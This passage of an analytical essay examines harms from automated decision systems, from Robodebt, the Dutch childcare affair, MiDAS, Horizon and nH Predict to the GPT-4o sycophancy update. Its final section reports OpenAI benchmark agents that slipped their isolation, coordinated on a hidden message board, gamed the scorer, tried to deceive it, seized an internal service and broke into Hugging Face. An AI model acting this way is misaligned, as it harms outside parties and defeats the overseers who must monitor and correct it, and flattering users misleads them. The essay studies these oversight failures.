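The agency can test reviewers more directly by planting decisions it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch, while making sure that none reaches a real claimant. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. Planting errors may also help reviewers stay alert by making errors less rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent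 when only one in a hundred did.

Written reasons create a record that a tribunal can examine. But if the agency requires them only when a reviewer disagrees with the tool, it penalises disagreement. Suppose a reviewer has an average of ninety seconds for each of 300 cases, and an explanation takes ten minutes. If she writes twenty explanations, she has less than a minute for each of the other cases. The agency could lower her quota for each explanation she writes, or also require reasons for a random sample of approvals. It could also ask her to record her own view of some cases before she sees the tool's answer, which prevents the answer from influencing her and shows how well she judges alone. She would need more than ninety seconds for each of these cases because she would have to read the full file.

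Mitchell and colleagues recommend other measures, including breaks, regular practice without AI, and using reviewers who gain nothing from approving a result. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measured override rate is subject to Goodhart's law. If a manager sets a target of 3 per cent, reviewers can meet it by overriding easy cases at random. Tests with planted errors are harder to game, as long as reviewers cannot recognise the errors.

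Green would move the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and the public could then review the decision. Caputo proposes "deference to audit" to encourage agencies to keep checking their tools after adoption. American courts would defer to an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited its tools against set standards of accuracy, fairness and quality. One audit could support thousands of decisions, so the cost of checking would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

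An institution can fix faults that an individual reviewer cannot, by withdrawing the tool, lowering the quota or ordering the supplier to show the original letter beside the summary. But it needs time to gather evidence. If it tests a reviewer by planting one error each working day, it will have planted about 60 in three months. If she catches 36, her true detection rate is probably between 47 and 71 per cent. A provider that replaces its model every six weeks will have changed it twice by then, and the new version may make mistakes that she has not learned to look for.

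## Cases of harm in public administration

Frequent updates make a model harder to review, but governments have also done great harm with automated systems whose rules barely changed for years. Inquiries and courts have established in some detail who could have stopped these systems and why they didn't. Their findings provide some evidence of whether speed or concentration caused the harm.

### Robodebt

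Robodebt began with a package of welfare measures that the Australian government adopted in its May 2015 budget. The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering benefits it thought it had overpaid. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later examined the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

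The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had found 866,857 possible overpayments over three years by comparing its records with those of the tax office. Until then, its staff had checked about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Doing this for hundreds of thousands of people would have used up the savings, so the department automated the work. The Commission noted that the earlier checks had probably already found most of the money.

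The new system sent each person a letter asking them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or confirmed that the employer's total was right, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. But the law based each fortnightly payment on what the person earned in that fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer correctly tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year. The system averages this to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. It also underestimates her earnings while she was working, but she received no benefit then, so this does not offset the error. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150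 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real rules, she would appear to owe A$5,525. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty.

More generally, someone who earns w dollars a fortnight for k fortnights and claims benefits for the rest of the year appears to have hidden

w × k × (26 − k) / 26 dollars.

Averaging produces no error for a person who works all year at a steady wage, and the largest error for one who works exactly half the year. The method was therefore least accurate for people who moved between work and benefits. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the data for the Commission, had warned about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

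Many people had little chance to correct the error. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent contacted the department, partly because letters went to old addresses. Those who replied might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for six months. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

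### Who could have stopped Robodebt

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a note reporting the department's advice that the law would have to change. Within weeks the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new law was needed and did not mention averaging. The Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the advice had changed, in a passage quoted in the Federal Court ruling *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

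The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017. Officials gave him a false account of the earlier legal advice, and he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then used his report to answer critics, so the failed oversight did more harm than no oversight would have.

People who appealed to a tribunal often won. In an earlier Federal Court ruling, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) counts about 29 tribunal decisions by the end of May 2017 that rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easy to do because the tribunal did not publish these decisions.

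The public had known of the problem since December 2016, soon after the department expanded from a limited release covering about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Newspapers reported wrong debts and a young man's suicide. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, responded partly by using information about benefit recipients in the media, which the Commission called an abuse of power. A law firm advised in an August 2018 draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had the draft finalised.

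Court cases ended the scheme. When one woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. After a second challenge, the government's most senior legal adviser concluded that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government abandoned the practice on 19 November 2019, almost three years after the first wave of complaints.

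### Who paid and who answered

Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

The government promised to refund the money it had recovered, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay a further A$112 million in a class action. When Murphy approved that settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He cited the saying that "a stuff up" is usually a likelier explanation than a conspiracy. The Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly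 indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation.

Information therefore made a large difference to the consequences, but it came late. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than a decade after many of the debts were raised. People also had to register to be paid, and about 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Even if all of them were eligible, that is fewer than three in ten of those with unlawful debts. The New Daily puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. Most of that is money the government had no lawful basis to claim.

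Individual officials and ministers suffered far less. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* investigated six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two. Mark Withnell had misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission referred neither for prosecution because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* names Morrison, by then a former prime minister, among the six and notes that the investigation made no corruption finding against him.

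Haste contributed to the harm in this case. The department launched the online system without properly evaluating its trials or testing the screens on users, and the Commission blames the rush for some technical faults, such as deleted income records. A slower launch might have exposed the problem when a few thousand people had received letters, rather than hundreds of thousands. But averaging was a deliberate choice, and the government defended it for years after its flaws were obvious. The technology was not advancing quickly either, since the calculation needed only division. The department's clients depended on it, but it did not rely on a dominant supplier.

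### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office, which paid childcare benefits, was also under pressure to recover money. The government strengthened its checks after a benefit fraud scandal in 2013, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the government expected the checks to bring in at least as much as they cost.

A model gave each application a risk score. According to Amnesty, it learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and one factor it used was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then examined the applications with the highest scores. The model gave no reasons for its scores, so the official could not tell whether an application had scored high because of the paperwork or because of the applicant's nationality.

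Under a separate rule, a family that had received €10,000 might have to repay all of it if it could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its own share of the fees. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019 parents had to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes. Tens of thousands were falsely accused of fraud, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

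The tax office's algorithm was only partly responsible for the Dutch child benefit affair, although NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the affair to it. The unjust demands began years before the risk model. The model influenced whom the tax office investigated, and the repayment rule determined how much those parents could owe. With a proportionate rule, a biased model would still have been discriminatory, but it would have ruined fewer families.

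Almost every institution that could have intervened failed to. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part (DutchNews.nl, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). The country's highest administrative court upheld demands for full repayment until October 2019. Reporting by the broadcaster RTL brought the affair to wide attention in 2018 (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

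The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician in Australia, contrasted this with Robodebt, over which no Australian minister had lost a job. He had an obvious interest in the comparison. The Dutch resignation was also a smaller sacrifice than it seemed, since an election was due two months later and Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next government. A minister later admitted that institutional racism was a problem at the tax office, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefits affair recovery operation is ‘stuck’* (2022).

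The government has admitted the damage but has struggled to repair it. It promised each victim at least €30,000 and had recognised almost 38,000 people as affected by October 2024, according to NL Times' *childcare benefits scandal*. NL Times (2025) reported a warning that compensation could take 20 years unless the government intervened. The work was still under way when the government published its 22nd progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), in February of that year.

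Some of the compensation may also have gone to the wrong people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on internal documents and people closely involved. At €30,000 each, these payments would total at least €600 million. The finance ministry replied that it could not draw a firm conclusion about the number. Officials had assumed that the tax office's records of its letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had never received one. This was understandable after years of presuming parents guilty, but it shows how missing records can undermine compensation as well as investigations.

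### Michigan's automated fraud findings

MiDAS, a system that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in October 2013, could decide by itself that a person had committed fraud, whereas the Dutch model only selected people for examination. The agency wanted to catch more fraud with fewer staff. When an employer's records conflicted with a worker's claim, MiDAS sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could treat her silence as fraud. It also repeated Robodebt's averaging error on a smaller scale, by spreading a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over 13 weeks.

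The penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when their refund failed to arrive, and by then the deadline to appeal had passed.

In August 2017, the agency announced that it had reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first 22 months and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 per cent. MiDAS had decided 40,195 of the cases alone, and 85 per cent of those findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. Still, the 44 per cent error rate is consistent with the experiments in which reviewers followed a machine's bad advice.

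Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that August. It later refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that victims could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state settled for $20 million, and public money again covered nearly all the costs.

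### A-level grades in England

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its A-levels, the school-leaving exams on which most university places depend. The government told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep grades in line with earlier years. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Except in small classes, Ofqual's algorithm ignored the predicted grades. It used the ranking to assign grades based mainly on the school's results from the previous three years. A brilliant pupil could miss the top grade because nobody at her school had recently achieved it.

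Ofqual had received warnings. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts to advise on the method, but they declined to sign the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted. A parliamentary committee raised concerns about fairness in July. Ministers also knew that Scotland had abandoned similar adjustments on 11 August, two days before the English results came out.

On 13 August, pupils learned that the algorithm had lowered about 39 per cent of teachers' predicted grades. After protests, threats of legal action and complaints from members of the governing party, the government restored the teachers' grades on 17 August. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned within two weeks, and the education department's top civil servant lost his post. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed in office for another year.

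The speed of this correction complicates any simple claim that hasty automation escapes accountability. Ofqual developed and applied its method in about five months, faster than Australia built Robodebt, and the system lasted four days. But the correction was crude, because the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to 38 per cent, which disadvantaged applicants from other years competing for the same places.

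### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Horizon used no machine learning. At the end of each accounting period, it calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the branch had less, the Post Office treated the shortfall as a debt that the branch manager owed under contract, and often as evidence of theft or false accounting.

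The Post Office investigated these cases and brought many of the prosecutions itself, although it was also the supposed victim. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the managers had no access to Fujitsu's records of known faults. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert witness had not told courts about bugs he knew of. Until 2020, the Post Office did not disclose this advice to the people convicted in its prosecutions.

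The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted and finds that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair. *Computer Weekly* reported the managers' complaints in 2009, but the High Court did not rule that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" until December 2019, after 555 managers had sued. They settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024, after a television drama made the case famous.

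Of these cases, Horizon best fits the premise about dependence. Fujitsu held the technical evidence, and the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract after an attempt to replace Horizon with an IBM system failed. But the Post Office depended on one supplier for one product, which can happen even in a market with many competitors. It also had its own reasons to stay silent, since admitting the faults would have called years of prosecutions into question.

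### Why some errors ended sooner

The table compares the time between the first prominent warning about each system and the decision or ruling that ended the practice or established the fault.

| Case | First prominent warning | End of the practice or decisive ruling | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades | Results day, August 2020 | Government restores teachers' grades, August 2020 | Four days |
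| MiDAS | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | Agency stops automated findings, August 2015 | Four months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | Highest administrative court changes its position, October 2019 | Two years |
| Robodebt | Press reports, December 2016 | Government ends averaging, November 2019 | Three years |
| Horizon | *Computer Weekly*, May 2009 | High Court judgment, December 2019 | Ten years |

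Which warning counts as the first is debatable. Ofqual had critics before results day, and some branch managers had disputed Horizon's figures since its introduction. Using different dates would change the delays but probably not the order of the cases.

The evidence available to the victims explains much more of this than the age of the technology does. A-level pupils all received their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' earlier judgements, and within hours schools, parents and newspapers could see that the problem was widespread. A branch manager with a shortfall saw only her own accounts, and Post Office staff told some managers that nobody else was having trouble.

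It also mattered whether a system implied wrongdoing. Nobody thought a pupil with a low grade had done anything wrong, but the other four systems marked people as debtors, fraudsters or thieves. People accused of dishonesty are less likely to speak publicly, and others are slower to believe them. Australian ministers had encouraged that suspicion by talking about welfare cheats, although the Commission heard evidence that such fraud was minuscule.

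Correction was also easier for the English government, which had a complete set of alternative grades and could adopt them in one announcement. The Australian government would have had to give up savings it had already put in its budget, and the Post Office would have had to reopen hundreds of convictions.

Some forums could judge an automated system as a whole, while others could judge only individual decisions. The Michigan lawsuit challenged the practice of automated fraud findings. The Australian tribunal set aside individual debts, so the department could lose repeatedly without changing anything. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish decisions with important legal conclusions, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies let independent experts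 examine their algorithms. These reforms are inexpensive and do not depend on how advanced the software is.

### Whether the cases count against rapid AI development

These cases support the premise about metrics. Officials trusted a savings target, a risk score or a cash balance over the people it described, and appeals failed to correct their mistakes. The evidence is less representative than it looks, because inquiries investigate disasters and seldom study automated systems that work. The cases also give little support to the claims about AI companies, because the haste was in how governments introduced the systems. All of the systems came before frontier models were in general use, and all except the Dutch risk model ran on fixed rules or ordinary statistics.

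Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's report, published in 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a Robodebt judgment. After Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors, Deloitte repaid part of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte did not say that the model had caused the errors, and the department said the recommendations still stood. The correction took only weeks because anyone could look up the references, and no jobseeker is known to have lost money.

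ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a member of the US government's cost-cutting team, working to a 30-day deadline, had used general-purpose language models to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract and valued some at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. The department said its staff reviewed the selections, but ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the listed contracts. ProPublica did not establish that the tool was the reason. Haste clearly contributed, though the deadline came from the White House, not an AI company.

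Neither case involved the kind of harm that the argument about AI companies predicts, in which people suffer because a provider changed its model too quickly for testing or because an agency could not afford to leave its supplier. Such harm may be rare or hard to recognise. If an agency doesn't record which version of a model it used for each decision, a claim wrongly refused because of an update looks like any other mistake.

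## Cases of harm in companies and AI laboratories

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. Outsiders know which version caused the problem because OpenAI published two accounts of how it came to release the update. Companies rarely disclose this much. Most of what the public knows about Facebook's ranking system comes from leaked documents, and many of the claims about UnitedHealth's prediction tool come from an undecided lawsuit.

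### The GPT-4o update

After a model learns to predict text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the training software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press to rate a reply.

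Adding a new signal can change which reply scores highest, even if the old signals remain. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.54. If approval makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering reply overtakes the honest one once approval counts for more than 37.5 per cent. OpenAI has not published its real weights. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

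The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model were worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions, and it launched the update, which it later described as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers' impressions.

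The update reached all users by 25 April. The model flattered users, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second account, OpenAI said it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good.

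The main cause of the harm in this case was the use of user approval as a metric. OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing users and then tested it partly by checking whether users were pleased, so the trial was not an independent check. Only the testers provided one, and they had no quantitative result to weigh against the other measurements.

The evidence about speed is weaker. Neither account mentions a deadline, but OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and a company that updates a model so often has less time to follow up on a tester's vague unease. Speed also helped, since a slower company might have left the update in place for weeks. Concentration mattered mainly because the new default personality reached all of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500 million people, within two days. Users could switch to a rival's chatbot, but those who enjoyed the flattery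 had no reason to.

### What later lawsuits allege

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself that April, alleged that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

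Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medicine and told her not to mention it to a doctor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that she had used a model it has since discontinued. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT the day after she died.

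Neither death happened while the April update was in use. Raine died two weeks before its release, and Wan died almost ten months after OpenAI withdrew it. If the families are right, GPT-4o was at fault more generally, and restoring the earlier version did not fix the problem. A court would also have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot, which is hard to establish for one person.

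State governments make broader claims. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, with the same lawyers and many identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarise the main charge as false claims of safety. The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent, and that it rushed from one release to the next without enough safety testing. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Proof that haste led OpenAI to skip tests would supply the evidence about speed that the company's own accounts lack.

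No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true. A California judge is handling many of the private cases in a coordinated proceeding, and the states' claims are before nine state courts.

### Facebook's points for anger

Facebook had already seen the effects of software that treats a reaction as a sign of value. In January 2018 it announced that its News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" between people. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this would be better for users' well-being than passive scrolling. According to internal documents, the company also made the change because people had been commenting and posting less.

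Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz published the scoring system in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021, using documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied.

| Response to a post | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or sharing without adding text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or share | 30 |

Facebook adjusted these points according to how closely the people were connected, then predicted how likely each user was to respond in each way. If a user has a 40 per cent chance of liking a photograph of her cousin's baby and a 1 per cent chance of writing a long comment, the photograph scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.7 before adjustments. A post that insults her political party might have only a 5 per cent chance of a like, but a 5 per cent chance of an angry emoji and a 4 per cent chance of a long, furious comment. Because the formula counts angry responses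 as meaningful interactions, this post scores 0.05 + 0.25 + 1.2 = 1.5, and she sees it first.

Warnings came from inside and outside the company. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told a Facebook official that the system rewarded his site's most divisive articles. Facebook's researchers reported that political parties in Europe had changed what they posted, and one Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent. Data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

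In 2020 Facebook stopped favouring posts about politics and health on the basis of how likely people were to share them. According to an internal email, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this change to other subjects if it would materially reduce the number of meaningful social interactions, the metric that had caused the problem.

Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post that Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji in ranking posts from five times that of a like to four in 2018, and to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active as before. The company took more than two years to learn that, at least for this emoji, it could reduce harmful content without the feared loss of user activity.

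Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. Later research gives this some support. In an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues ran with Meta's cooperation and published in 2023, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months around the 2020 US election. They saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources, and their political views became no less polarised. Facebook was taking extra measures against misinformation for part of that time, which may have reduced the difference between the two feeds. The experiment also could not show how the ranking had affected newspapers and political parties, which had adapted to it in ways that affected all users.

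Concentration mattered more for Facebook than for GPT-4o. Facebook had over two billion users, and publishers and political parties that relied on it for an audience could not easily leave. They had to write posts that Facebook's ranking system scored highly, or lose readers to competitors that did. Speed explains little of the harm, because Facebook had years of warnings and the staff to study them. Outsiders could not question the ranking weights until Haugen released them.

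### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Patients' families say an algorithm at the insurer UnitedHealth determined how long old people could stay in a nursing home. The tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020.

The health news site STAT published an investigation in November 2023, and two families sued the same week. One was the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for almost a year, until he died.

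Internal documents showed that in 2023 naviHealth aimed to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's forecast, and employees who missed this target risked discipline. For a forecast of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff would have had almost no room to disagree with the algorithm. Even if managers applied it as an average over many patients, it would have discouraged staff from asking for more time.

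UnitedHealthcare says that its medical directors make the decisions, following the rules of Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that the company describes the tool as a way for clinical staff to plan care. The company's account and the allegations against it could both be partly true. A doctor may sign every refusal after seeing a file prepared by a colleague who has a target to meet. The court would need to know how often the doctors departed from the tool's forecast.

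The "90% error rate" that press reports often attribute to nH Predict is the plaintiffs' claim about the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. They also claim that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, if UnitedHealthcare had refused 100,000 patients, 200 would have appealed and 180 would have won, leaving 99,800 refusals unchecked. The overall error rate could be much lower than 90 per cent if patients with strong cases were more likely to appeal. But the frailest patients may have had strong cases and been too ill to pursue them. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* quotes the plaintiffs' allegation that the company relied on patients' "impaired conditions" and lack of resources to keep appeals rare.

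Federal investigators found a similar pattern without relying on the plaintiffs. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the nursing care refusals that naviHealth had processed and patients appealed, compared with about 95 per cent of all appealed refusals of such care. The small gap suggests that insurers in this part of the private Medicare market often refused care wrongly, whether or not they used naviHealth.

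In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the three largest insurers in that market. It found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, a period in which it was automating parts of its review. Its refusal rate for nursing homes was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. The company said that the report misrepresented its practices. Refusals rose as automation did, but the figures do not show that nH Predict was the reason, since a company can also refuse more claims by telling its doctors to be stricter.

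Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because he could decide them by reading the insurance documents. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of granting any appeal that reaches a late stage, so that no patient completes the appeals process. If so, the patient gets a remedy but no court rules on the practice, the outcome Australian officials had hoped for in one Robodebt case.

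In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. By October, the case was moving towards a decision on whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of everyone affected. No court has found that the tool caused wrongful refusals.

If the allegations are true, the harm came from turning a forecast into a target. An estimate of 20 days is useful to a nurse planning a patient's return home. Once her job depends on meeting that estimate, the company can't use the length of the stay to check the forecast, because she has made it come true. Rapid AI development played no evident part, but concentration may have, since naviHealth also served Humana, the second-largest insurer in the private Medicare market. A patient who switched between the two insurers could have been assessed by the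 same algorithm.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of these tasks, some of which may have been impossible, but the agents kept trying.

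OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among the 198 tasks that no model had solved.

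In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test (OpenAI (2026)). METR concluded that the models seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer, so they looked for information about it and ways to deceive it. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the attack on another company did not raise the agents' scores.

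These agents were responding to a rule that did not exist, whereas Goodhart's law usually describes people or systems that exploit a metric's real weaknesses. Training had probably encouraged the agents' behavior, because OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more frequent during one of the main model's training runs and that the training reinforced them.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

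| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but those on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests after making repairs |
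| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered its part in the breach when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then disclosed its role publicly within a day, whereas it waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. It may have acted faster with Hugging Face because Hugging Face had already announced its own breach.

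The agents worked quickly, but OpenAI's staff had more than six weeks to act between the first sighting of the message board and the break-in. Colleagues noticed the board in May and again in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about it or see why it mattered, which is an example of the problem of many hands within one company. OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on these tests.

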